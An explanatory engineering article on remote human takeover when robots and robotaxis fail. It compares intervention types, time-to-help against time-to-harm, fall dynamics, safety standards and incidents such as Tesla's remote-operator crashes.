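# Remote human takeover when robots fail: how to design it and how to judge it

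## What remote takeover is and what it is meant to do

Remote takeover is any intervention by a person in another place after a robot's own control has failed or stalled. Companies that run robots with no staff on site commonly present it as their fallback. *Fallback Strategy*, a glossary entry by the robot maker Humanoid, says without qualification that a remote teleoperator can "intervene instantly" when a robot fails at a task because of uncertainty, sensor noise or unexpected conditions. It calls the handoff, meaning the passage of control from robot to person, "seamless" and says the client experiences no disruption. The analyst firm ABI Research also uses the phrase "intervene instantly" in *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures*, which describes teleoperation as a risk-mitigation layer for companies that adopt humanoids.

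That claim is testable, but the glossary entry leaves out most of the details needed to test it, including how much delay still counts as "instantly" and what exactly the teleoperator does.

The robots in question are increasingly generalist robots, which often have arms or legs and rely on a learned control model to handle many tasks in places that weren't built for robots. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT Astra, a general-purpose model that takes in images and text, directed a Unitree G1 humanoid to tidy a kitchen it had never seen, with no training data from that room. The robot gathered coffee bags, threw out spoiled cartons of milk and juice, and in another run fetched medicine that was out of view at the start. This breadth makes a fallback hard to specify. Engineers can list most of the ways a welding arm on a production line fails, but nobody has such a list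 for a robot in a stranger's kitchen. The operator (the remote person, whatever their job title) may have to deal with any of the possible failures.

### What the remote person can do

The most careful definitions come from automated road vehicles, and they carry over to other robots fairly well.

In **direct control**, the operator moves the robot in real time. For cars, this is usually called remote driving. For example, when 1X's home humanoid, NEO, faces complicated chores, a company employee in a virtual-reality headset operates it and sees through its cameras (Merritt, 2025, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). In a trial run with a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously.

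In **remote assistance**, the operator answers a question or suggests a goal or a path, but software still controls the robot's movement. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how this works in robotaxis. The car's software sends an operator a specific request for information, and it can use or reject the advice it receives.

Remote assistance and remote driving can look the same at the operator's desk, so *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by where the operator's input enters the vehicle's software. It divides driving software into three stages: Sense (what is out there), Plan (what to do about it) and Act (the controllers and actuators that turn wheels and press brakes). The operator is assisting if the input enters at Sense or Plan, and driving if it enters at Act. The paper's example is a car that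 has stopped for a shadow it classified as an obstacle. An operator could use a steering wheel and pedals to steer straight over the shadow, but this would still be assistance if the car's software took the input only as information that the road is clear, then planned and drove the path itself. The same test works for a robot arm. A hand movement tracked by a headset may drive the joints directly, or it may assist the robot by marking which handle to grasp.

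**Continuous monitoring** means watching in real time, whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) defines the observer as someone who has only indirect influence and cannot take over any of the driving. Serve Robotics, which had more than 2,000 sidewalk delivery robots at the end of 2025, says in its annual report that remote supervisors monitor the fleet through video streams and assist at some intersections. Airlines have an older version, in which a dispatch office follows each flight from start to finish, including its weather and mechanical condition. Waymo cites this practice to explain what its own operators do not do.

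Sources disagree on whether monitoring should be its own category. Shi and colleagues include it in driving and assistance, arguing that nobody can monitor well without knowing what to look for and what to do about it. The British standards body, BSI (2023), goes further and classes watching the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving. By that definition, a company is driving remotely if its safety depends on someone watching and ready to take the controls, however rarely that person does so.

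A **remote stop** is a single command that halts the robot or puts it in some other minimal-risk state, a condition it enters to keep danger low when it cannot go on. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, class it as remote intervention, along with releasing a stopped vehicle and sounding its horn. A stop takes so little time that a fleet manager, who looks after many vehicles at once, could issue it. However, Wolf and colleagues are unsure whether someone watching a whole fleet knows enough about one vehicle to decide. The command also doesn't suit every machine. A shuttle bus can halt at the kerb, but an aircraft cannot halt in the air, and a two-legged robot carrying a full pan may not be able to halt safely.

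### The chain from failure to recovery

However the person intervenes, several things have to happen in order before the intervention does any good.

| Step | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Failure | The robot's behaviour departs from what the task or safety requires |
| Notice | The robot's software, a bystander or a remote observer detects the departure |
| Request | A help request, the message that asks for an operator, reaches the control centre |
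| Wait | An operator becomes free |
| Picture | Video and other sensor data reach the operator's screen |
| Understanding | The operator works out what is around the robot, what it means and what will happen next |
| Decision | The operator chooses a response and enters it |
| Execution | The command travels back and takes effect on the robot |
| Return | The operator hands control back and the robot resumes |

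**Time to help** is the time from the start of the failure until the remote human's action takes effect on the robot. If the steps follow one another, it is their sum:

$$T_{\text{help}} = t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{request}} + t_{\text{wait}} + t_{\text{picture}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{execute}}$$

The operator returns control after the robot has received help, so this step is not included in the sum. It still keeps the operator busy, so the next robot waits longer.

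**Time to harm** is the time from the start of the failure until damage can no longer be prevented. A remote human can prevent harm only if

$$T_{\text{help}} < T_{\text{harm}}$$

Time to harm runs out before the damage happens. Suppose a humanoid walks at 1.4 metres per second, the walking speed that 1X's *NEO* page lists, and loses track of a glass door 2.8 metres ahead. It will hit the door after two seconds. If it needs 0.7 metres to stop, however, the stop has to begin after 2.1 metres, at one and a half seconds. A command that takes effect at 1.8 seconds arrives before the collision and is still too late. (The distances are invented.)

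"Instantly" may describe only one term in this sum. Waymo compares the speed of its link to the blink of an eye, but that covers only the time data spend in transit, not the time an operator needs to become free and understand the scene. The type of intervention also changes which terms matter. Someone who is already watching one robot's video needs no help request and has no queue, while an assistance service that waits for requests has to go through every step. Since most of the terms vary from case to case, the average time to help can be below the limit even when the slow cases, which cause the harm, exceed it.

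In *NEO Home Robot*, 1X's launch statement for NEO, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) offer owners the chance to schedule a "1X Expert" for chores the robot does not yet know. Engadget's *1X Neo is a $20,000 home robot that will learn chores* adds that an operator cannot take control without the owner's approval, that owners can mark parts of the home as off limits, and that the company can blur people in the operator's view. ABI Research instead describes a 1X team member on standby, ready to "jump into" NEO before a failure spoils the customer's experience. The company's own pages are the better guide, and they describe help that is scheduled in advance, with a long wait by design. This is reasonable for chores such as folding laundry, but it does not help with failures that need an immediate response, such as a glass sliding off a table.

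Wolf and colleagues describe a slower but more defensible arrangement. They worked with specialists in teleoperation, vehicle automation and fleet operation to draw a state diagram of the takeover process for an automated vehicle. The vehicle normally drives unmonitored. When its software cannot solve a problem, the vehicle first brings itself to a safe stop (a minimal-risk manoeuvre) and automatically requests an operator. The operator assesses the situation while the vehicle is stationary. If the reason for the stop has gone, the operator releases the vehicle to continue. If something blocks the planned route, the operator starts an alternative manoeuvre by assistance or remote driving. If neither works, the operator switches the automation off and a field worker goes to the vehicle. After a successful manoeuvre, the vehicle drives on under observation until the operator ends the session.

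Because the vehicle stops before anyone answers, the operator's delay wastes time and perhaps blocks a lane, but it need not cause a collision. This depends on the vehicle always being able to reach a suitable safe state by itself, which Wolf and colleagues openly assume. A humanoid on a staircase may have no such state to reach, and then the operator's speed affects safety. Wolf and colleagues leave the required response time for developers to define and test in practice.

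### Three jobs for one person

Humanoid's entry calls the fallback a "safety and continuity mechanism". The phrase combines two purposes that can conflict under pressure, and it omits a third. Continuity means that a remote human finishes the task, such as putting away the dishes or delivering a parcel. Safety means that the human prevents harm to people and property. The third purpose is oversight, which is the power to notice and stop behaviour that nobody wants, including behaviour that the robot's own software has logged as a success.

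Under its standard definitions, remote assistance is meant to help finish the task. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that most of the car literature starts from, defines it as event-driven information or advice that helps a trip continue when the automated system meets a situation it cannot manage. BSI's definition explicitly excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. A fleet that has only remote assistance must therefore rely on equipment on the vehicle for protection against an imminent crash.

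Companies broadly accept this. In 2026 the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven developers of automated vehicles about their remote operators. According to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven assured it that their driving software would ignore dangerous advice. The office contrasts these assurances with a case investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from an operator and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. One case cannot show how often the onboard check fails, but it does show that an operator whose formal role is to give advice can introduce a hazard that the software doesn't catch.

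The GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), an article on the website of a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a similar case from March 2026, in which a Coco Robotics delivery robot hit a glass bus shelter on a Chicago pavement. Dull light had made the glass hard for the robot's sensors to detect, and a remote operator decided to steer around one of the shelter's posts, through the shelter. Coco's head of government relations attributed the crash to the conditions and to operator judgment, and denied that the sensors had malfunctioned. The operator was doing the continuity job, finding a way past an obstacle so that the delivery could go on, but caused the damage that the safety job is meant to prevent.

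Serve Robotics argues that robots which rely primarily on human oversight cannot reach the highest levels of safety, because people make mistakes. Its robots therefore brake by themselves if a supervisor's command would cause a collision. The argument is sound but incomplete, because onboard protection can miss a clean pane of glass, as a remote person can. Two days before the Coco crash, one of Serve's own robots went through the glass of another Chicago shelter, and Serve's chief executive said that three sensors had failed at the same moment.

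Oversight needs a different arrangement, because the robot may not detect that anything is wrong. Waymo's operators respond to requests from the car and do not watch continuously, which works when the software detects that it is stuck. Software that misreads a scene with high confidence sends no request, so the chain stops at its second step, however many operators are on duty. Operators can exercise oversight only if they can learn of a problem by a route that does not depend on the robot's own judgment. In the system Wolf and colleagues describe, a fleet manager can spot odd behaviour or inconsistent data that the vehicle has not reported, and can then call in an operator.

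The overseer also needs the authority to act. Under NEO's approval rule, the owner decides whether to let an operator in. The rule protects privacy, which is a strong reason to have it in a private home. But 1X says owners can schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home, and while they are away, it is unclear whether anyone could notice a problem and stop the robot.

### The example fleet

The most useful numbers for estimating how large the remote job becomes are not public. All seven car companies declined to tell Senator Markey's office how often their operators intervene. The example fleet below therefore uses invented figures, only to show the arithmetic.

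The fleet has 1,000 generalist robots at work at the same time. Each attempts 10 tasks an hour, 1 task in 100 goes wrong, and each help request takes up 3 minutes of an operator's time. Then

$$1{,}000 \text{ robots} \times 10 \text{ tasks per hour} \times \frac{1}{100} = 100 \text{ failures per hour}$$

That is one failure every 36 seconds on average. At the same 99 per cent success rate, a customer sees a single robot fail only once in 10 hours of work. If the fleet doubles, the success rate has to rise to 99.5 per cent to keep the number of failures the same.

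The calculation treats every failure as one help request, which is optimistic because some failures will go unnoticed and others will need a second request. It also spreads the failures evenly over the hour. It counts a dropped sock and a pan of hot oil near a child as one failure each, although only the pan needs an operator in well under two minutes. The 3 minutes are the time an operator spends on a request after picking it up. They are not the fleet's time to help, because they leave out the time the robot has already spent waiting.

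## Working out which failures leave time for a remote human

Designing a fallback starts with listing the robot's failures and estimating how soon each could cause harm, because a remote human has to act within that time. The estimate should be the shortest credible time, not the average. It also depends on where the robot is. A delivery robot with a dead motor is a nuisance on a pavement, but on a railway line the remote human has to act before the next train arrives.

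Sorting failures into three rough bands, by how soon they do damage, is enough to begin with. Falls, crushing grips and collisions do damage within about a second. A load slipping out of a gripper, or water spreading towards a socket, may take several seconds. A robot that is stuck, lost or blocking a corridor usually leaves minutes or more to respond.

Fast failures make up a substantial share of the 126 recorded accidents between people and humanoids that *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts by type. Falls onto a person account for 14.3 per cent, blows from an arm or torso for 11.9 per cent, crushing or pinching at a handover for 9.5 per cent and swinging legs for 7.9 per cent. Together, these four types account for 55 events, or 44 per cent. These percentages are shares of one collection of accidents and don't measure how often accidents happen per hour of work.

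### How long a humanoid takes to fall

The simplest useful model of a falling humanoid is an inverted pendulum, here a stiff, uniform rod that pivots at the feet. Let the rod have height $h$ and lean at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical, with no help from the ankles. Gravity pulls at its midpoint, and its moment of inertia about the feet is $mh^2/3$, so

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{3g}{2h}\sin\theta$$

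The mass cancels out, so a heavy robot falls as fast as a light one of the same height. While the lean is small, a robot that starts at rest at an angle $\theta_0$ follows

$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0\cosh(t/\tau), \qquad \tau=\sqrt{\frac{2h}{3g}}$$

For a height of 1.70 metres, $\tau$ is 0.34 seconds. The time to reach the floor comes from the full equation:

$$T = \tau\int_{\theta_0}^{\pi/2}\frac{d\theta}{\sqrt{2(\cos\theta_0-\cos\theta)}}$$

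This gives a fall time of 1.24 seconds from a starting lean of 5 degrees and 1.00 second from 10 degrees. If a shove also sets the head moving at 1 metre per second, the fall from 5 degrees takes about 0.83 seconds.

Real falls are in the same range. In *ReLoco* (2026), experimenters kicked Tiangong 3.0, a humanoid 1.70 metres tall and weighing 64.5 kilograms. Over 30 trials, the falls took 0.96 seconds on average. Falls that ended face down averaged 0.78 seconds, falls onto the side 0.71 seconds and falls onto the back 1.38 seconds.

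A person who is waiting for a signal, with one button to press, needs roughly a quarter of a second to react. That seems to leave an operator most of a second to spare. But the robot becomes hard to save long before it reaches the floor. Suppose its toes extend 15 centimetres in front of its ankles, and the operator's command instantly restores full ankle strength. The ankles can pull the body back only while the lean, plus an allowance for how fast it is growing, stays below a limit that the length of the foot sets:

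$$\theta+\tau\dot\theta = \theta_0e^{t/\tau} < \frac{0.15}{h/2} \approx 10^\circ$$

From 5 degrees, the robot crosses this limit after 0.24 seconds. Human reaction time alone takes up all of that time, and the link adds further delay. Past the limit, the robot can avoid falling only by stepping, and its balance controller has to choose where the foot goes.

On-board software has a better chance than a remote human of preventing a fall. In *Standing Tall*, Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai (2025) tested a fall predictor for Digit, a two-legged robot 1.6 metres tall made by Agility Robotics. In simulation, it recognised a coming fall on average 0.42 seconds after the push began, with 1.17 seconds left before the fall. Switching to a recovery controller at that moment prevented 97 per cent of the falls. The robot was standing still, and some of the pushes built up gradually, so a walking robot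 may get less warning.

In the rod model, the robot's head hits the floor at $\sqrt{3gh}$, about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres per hour), though a real robot's knees bend and soften the landing. Some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of July 2026. Manufacturers told the newspaper that they knew of no serious injury or death. This is only partly reassuring, because some of the early robots work behind barriers, such as the Plexiglas cage around Agility's machines at one car-parts factory.

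### The collision in Santa Monica

Robotaxis face the same limit. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes one case. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between that car and the vehicle ahead of it. The Waymo car braked by itself, struck her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She reported minor injuries.

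The remote assistance agent, in Novi, Michigan, became involved after the collision, calling 911 and later directing the car to move to the kerb. At 17 mph a car covers 1.9 metres in the quarter of a second that a prepared person needs to react, so even someone watching the video live would have started braking late.

People could still have influenced the outcome beforehand by deciding how fast the car should pass a school at drop-off time. The US vehicle safety regulator is examining whether the car was cautious enough, as the Santa Monica Daily Press reported in *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. It is also examining what the car did after the impact. That is a separate problem with its own time to harm. In 2023, for example, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after the initial collision.

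In *ReLoco*, the humanoid Tiangong got back up from falls in 2.6 seconds on average, using a controller that senses the robot's posture and motion but has no camera input. This works well in a test area. If the robot may have landed on someone, it would be better for it to lie still until a remote human has looked, and once it has fallen there may be time for that.

### What has to run on the robot

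For fast failures, the protection has to be on the robot and ready before anything goes wrong. If 1 per cent of the example fleet's 100 hourly failures were fast, one would happen every hour, and hiring more operators would not prevent any of them.

**Speed and force limits** reduce the harm from a collision that nobody manages to avoid. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, explains how engineers turn measured thresholds for pain and injury into limits on a robot's speed. In a simple version, an arm of effective mass $m$ hits a body part that cannot move away, and the tissue behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$. If all the arm's kinetic energy goes into the spring, then

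$$\frac{1}{2}mv^2=\frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{mk}}$$

With an effective mass of 4 kilograms, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a force limit of 140 newtons (illustrative figures), the arm may move no faster than 0.44 metres per second. The force peaks about 0.02 seconds after contact, less than a tenth of a person's reaction time. A collision reflex, in which the robot senses the contact and stops or reverses the arm, may also be too late for that first peak. It is more useful against the sustained squeeze that can follow, such as when a hand is trapped against a table.

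**Separation monitoring** slows or stops the robot before a person gets within reach. The minimum distance between the sensor's detection line and the hazard is

$$S=KT+C$$

where $K$ is the person's approach speed, $T$ is the total time the system needs to stop and $C$ is an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, applied this to a Unitree G1 humanoid at Siemens, with a light curtain across the open side of its work area. They put the worst-case stopping time at about 1.1 seconds, most of it taken up by the robot's own movement. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, that requires 1.8 metres plus the allowance. If the system had to wait 5 more seconds for a remote human, the distance would grow to 9.8 metres, which is longer than most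 kitchens. A robot walking towards the person needs more still.

Stopping safely is harder for a humanoid than for a fixed arm. Cutting the power makes most industrial machines harmless, but it makes a walking biped fall over. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a version of this problem in an earlier Digit, which had its safety controller outside the robot. The robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller, so the company put a safety controller on board. The newer Digit 5 detects people nearby and moves out of the way, stops or sits down, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. Sitting down early is a sensible precaution because a seated robot would fall a much shorter distance.

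Sometimes a robot is moving too fast or is too far off balance to stop upright. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) presents software that estimates whether an upright stop is still possible and chooses a controlled fall if it isn't. The software successfully stopped the robot from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated starting states. That is a strong research result, but it failed from roughly 6,500 states, which is too many for someone standing next to the robot to rely on it.

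**Fall control** limits the damage when a fall is unavoidable. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor on a Unitree G1 that gives about 0.4 seconds' warning. A second controller then twists and folds the body so that sturdier parts land first. In simulation, peak contact force was 68 per cent lower than with the walking controller left on. On the physical robot, peak impulse was 22 per cent lower than when the joints simply went soft. The training rewards the robot for protecting its own head, hands and motors, but has no term for protecting a person underneath. The method also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, which rules out stairs.

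Padding softens a fall without relying on prediction, so it works even if every computer on the robot has crashed. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped a 5-kilogram weight from 1 metre onto a material that stiffens on impact. A 6-millimetre layer cut the peak force from 86.8 to 25.8 kilonewtons. Padding still can't make a falling 90-kilogram robot harmless.

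### What the standards require

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots (revised in 2025), and the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 define four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. The robot can hold a monitored stop, a person can guide it by hand, it can adjust its speed to keep its distance, or it can limit its power and force. None of these relies on a remote operator to prevent contact. But Ding and colleagues point out that both documents were written for machines that are safe once they stop or lose power.

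Ding and colleagues show that this affects certification. A conventional emergency stop that cuts power through two monitored switches has a calculated rate of about 7 dangerous failures per billion hours. No comparable figure exists for a humanoid, because nobody has established how often its balancing software fails dangerously.

ISO 13482 applies outside industry, including to robots in the home. Its 2014 edition, for personal care robots, requires the manufacturer to assess hazards and reduce them first through design, then through protective measures such as stops and limits on speed and force, and finally through information for the user.

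A standard for robots that must actively balance, ISO 25785-1, is still in development at ISO, the international standards body. The reason given in the proposal was that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. The standard was a working draft in June 2025, and by June 2026 a committee draft was out for consultation, with a wider ballot still required before publication. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict access, so it won't set the requirements for a humanoid in someone's home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control.

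### When there are seconds or minutes

Failures that take seconds are the hardest to assign. Suppose a plate is slipping through a robot's fingers at 1 centimetre per second, with 3 centimetres of grip left. That leaves three seconds to act before the plate falls, and from a height of 0.9 metres it then hits the floor in 0.43 seconds. An operator who is already watching might save it, but one who first has to receive a help request and make sense of the scene probably won't.

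The robot can often gain time without solving the whole problem. It can put a plate down, or turn off a tap and step back from the water, and then ask for help. If it fails to notice a spill near a socket, the household relies on a circuit breaker to cut the current.

Even many minutes may not be enough for a remote human to prevent a collision. On 15 January 2026, a Brightline passenger train destroyed a Coco Robotics delivery robot that had stopped on the tracks in Miami. FOX 7 Austin's *Caught on camera* (2026) describes video of the collision, and Patronis (2026), a US congressman, confirms the date in a letter to the NTSB and notes that no injuries were reported. The man who filmed it said the robot had been there for about 15 minutes and a delivery courier had called the company to give the robot's location. Coco attributed the incident to a "rare hardware failure", according to AI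 Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026).

The collision is well documented, but the 15-minute figure comes from one witness, who also said the train arrived within minutes of the courier's call. It is unclear when Coco's staff learned of the problem or whether anyone contacted the railway. If the hardware could no longer move the robot, no command from a remote operator would have helped, and someone would have had to lift it off the tracks or get the train stopped. A remote human can arrange either, but only with the robot's exact location, the railway's emergency number and someone close enough to send.

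The table assigns each kind of failure on this basis. "Neither" means that something else has to prevent the harm, such as the layout of the room or a person on the spot.

| Failure | Typical time to harm | Assign to | What this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid loses its balance | About 1 second to the floor, less to recover | On-board protection | Balance and fall control, padding, distance from people |
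| Arm strikes a person | About 0.02 seconds from contact to peak force | On-board protection | Speed and force limits, separation monitoring |
| Grip crushes a hand | Under a second | On-board protection | Grip-force limit, automatic release |
| Person steps into the robot's path | About a second | On-board protection | Automatic braking, lower speed where people may appear |
| Object has already left the gripper | Under half a second | Neither | People and fragile things kept clear |
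| Load is slipping, or the robot has noticed a spill | Seconds | On-board protection, then remote human | A safe first action before the help request |
| Spill that the robot has not noticed | Seconds | Neither, unless someone is already watching | Circuit breaker, suitable room layout |
| Robot is stuck, lost or blocking a passage but can still move | Minutes or more | Remote human | A help request and an available operator |
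| Robot has fallen and may be touching someone | Varies with the injury | On-board protection, then remote human | Robot stays still until an operator has looked |
| Robot cannot move and is in a dangerous place | Minutes, sometimes fewer | Neither | Someone on site, or a way to stop the traffic |

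## Choosing what the remote human may do

When a failure leaves enough time for a remote human to step in, the designer has to decide how much control that person gets. An operator with more control can free the robot from more kinds of trouble, but needs more skill and a better link, and the robot's software has fewer chances to catch a mistake. The table lists the usual options, from least to most control.

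| Power | What the link must carry | What the operator needs | What a wrong input can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | A picture or short clip, and a few seconds' delay does little harm | Brief attention, knowledge of local rules | The robot acts on a false fact |
| Approve a plan | The scene and the robot's intended movement | Enough understanding to see what the plan overlooks | The robot does something its own rules would have blocked |
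| Suggest a path or goal | A current view, with distances | A sense of space and of what the robot can do | The robot heads for the wrong place or object |
| Nudge at low speed | Live video for a short time | Full attention, knowledge of what is just out of view | A slow collision, or a worse position than before |
| Control directly | Steady live video with little delay | Full attention to one robot, practised skill | A collision, a fall or a dropped load |
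| Stop | One short command | Quick recognition of danger | A halt in a dangerous place |

Stopping comes last, even though it needs the least data, because it overrides everything else the robot is doing. The robot should always obey a stop command, but its software should choose how. For example, a car on a level crossing should drive off the rails before stopping.

### What the robotaxi companies allow

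Of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey in February and March 2026, six said that their operators do not drive. *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the company's driverless trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration. An operator can advise a truck when it sends a query, for example about an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

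May Mobility also gives its operators no access to the controls. They suggest or approve driving choices, including some that its letter says may take the vehicle "outside of its pre-approved driving behavior". An operator can therefore lift a restriction on the vehicle just by approving a request. For example, if a vehicle needs permission to cross a solid line around a parked lorry, a careless click lets it cross.

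When a Motional car needs help, it stops and sends a remote operator a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked pick-up area. The powers an operator needs may change with each generation of driving software. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6 per cent by early 2026. These figures don't show whether the total number of requests rose or fell.

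Waymo's operators handle requests ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and they need a separate certification for each kind. Waymo has also built a nudge tool for a car that has stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained operator can prompt the car to move a short distance out of the traffic lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. The operator has to judge the gap in traffic well, because the car needs 11 seconds to move 10 metres, in which time traffic at 65 mph covers about 325 metres. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

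Tesla lets its operators do more. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, change its destination and, as a last resort, drive it. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car limits them to 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or one of its field staff.

That is a benefit, since a car blocking a lane is a hazard until it moves. The advantage of Aurora's choice is that neither an employee nor an attacker who breaks into the system can drive its trucks remotely, because they have no remote-driving function. Tesla's tradeoff is worthwhile only if its operators can usually move a stuck car without hitting anything.

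### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three crashes that Tesla reported to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. In July 2025, a robotaxi in Austin would not move forward and the safety monitor on board asked for help. The remote operator accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, also in Austin, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In May 2026, an operator trying to get a car out of a dead-end road in Houston drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt.

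*Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reported in October that the count had since risen to five. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, adds that in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. The newsletter also found no crash under remote driving among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. That is expected, since those companies don't drive their cars remotely, and it doesn't show whose method is better at freeing a stuck car.

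Companies file these reports only after a crash, so successful rescues never appear in them. We therefore learn little from Lambert's correct observation that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision. Tesla does not publish the number of interventions, so the five crashes could represent one in 10 interventions if there were 50, or one in 1,000 if there were 5,000. Even with that number, five crashes would give only a rough rate. Under the usual statistical model for rare, independent events, a count of five is compatible with a long-run average of 1.6 to 11.7 crashes over the same period (a 95 per cent confidence interval).

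The reports show that a low speed limit doesn't prevent collisions, though it probably made these milder. A robotaxi is supposed to avoid obstacles like the fence and the barricade, but whatever protection was active under remote control did not prevent the impacts.

Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025, about one in nine of them under remote control. Operators drive only as a last resort, at 10 mph or less, so they almost certainly covered far less than a ninth of the distance. Crashes per mile were therefore probably more frequent under remote control than under the car's own software. But operators mostly took over where the software could not continue, so a higher rate wouldn't mean that they drove worse than the software would have in the same places.

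### Why arms and hands are harder

On its NEO product page, 1X calls the help that owners can book Scheduled Expert Mode and says the Expert can "remotely supervise" the robot. In the *Wall Street Journal* trial, however, a 1X employee controlled the robot's body directly. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes the reporter's account, in which NEO nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt.

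1X limits the possible damage by restricting what its robot, NEO, handles. In Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, 1X's chief executive says NEO can't pick up anything hot, sharp or too heavy. The restriction works roughly like a speed limit on a car, although NEO could still break fragile objects such as a wine glass. According to the product page, owners can also pilot NEO themselves from anywhere, with the mobile app and a VR device. An owner with no training could have much the same power as a 1X employee, whereas a Waymo operator needs certification even to answer a question.

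There is little evidence on NEO. 1X planned to make the first deliveries to private customers at the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, but OODA Loop notes that the company had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. Demonstrations are not a reliable way to find out. DigiconAsia's *Academic report reveals hidden human labor in humanoid-robot demos* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* investigation that found people often steer seemingly autonomous humanoids in real time.

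Waymo lets its operators suggest paths. This works for a car because a path is a line on the ground, and the line more or less determines which way the car points. It should also work for a delivery robot on a pavement. 1X can't simply copy this method for NEO, because a robot with arms needs much more information. Each of NEO's arms has 7 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and each hand has 22, which makes 58 for the two sides together. A line drawn for the hand to follow doesn't specify how the wrist turns, where the elbow goes or when each finger closes. If the operator draws the line on a flat camera image, it also doesn't specify how far away the hand should be.

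This is harder for a robot hand than for a car avoiding obstacles, because the hand has to touch things with the right force. When it pushes a plate, the plate moves, and the planned path may no longer work.

The most useful advice for a robot hand names an object and a result, such as "take the blue mug by its handle". This is enough if the robot stopped because it couldn't tell which mug to take. But if its fingers keep slipping off a wet handle, the operator needs some influence over the movement itself, or someone in the room has to pick up the mug. Factories usually have someone nearby who can do this, but a home may be empty.

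Direct control would solve some of these problems, but it would take a lot of staff time. The example fleet's 100 requests an hour take an average of 3 minutes each, or 300 minutes of operator time in total. That average could come from 80 answers of half a minute each and 20 direct-control sessions of 13 minutes each, in which case the sessions would use 260 of the 300 minutes. If better tools let operators replace half of those sessions with one-minute suggestions, the total would fall to 180 minutes.

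Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, suggests selling NEO as a robot that remote workers would operate to clean homes and hotels. This may be a more realistic business than promising full autonomy. But it makes the remote human the main worker and leaves open who steps in when that person or the link fails.

### Sharing the movement

Shared autonomy is an attempt to find something between advice and direct control. The person supplies the intent and the software supplies much of the motion. In a common form, which *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes as continuous control blending, the software combines the operator's command with its own. In the simplest version, the robot carries out a weighted average:

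$$u=(1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{human}}+\alpha\,u_{\text{software}}$$

Here $u$ is the movement command, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (direct control) to 1 (full autonomy). The software typically raises $\alpha$ as its estimate of what the operator wants becomes more certain.

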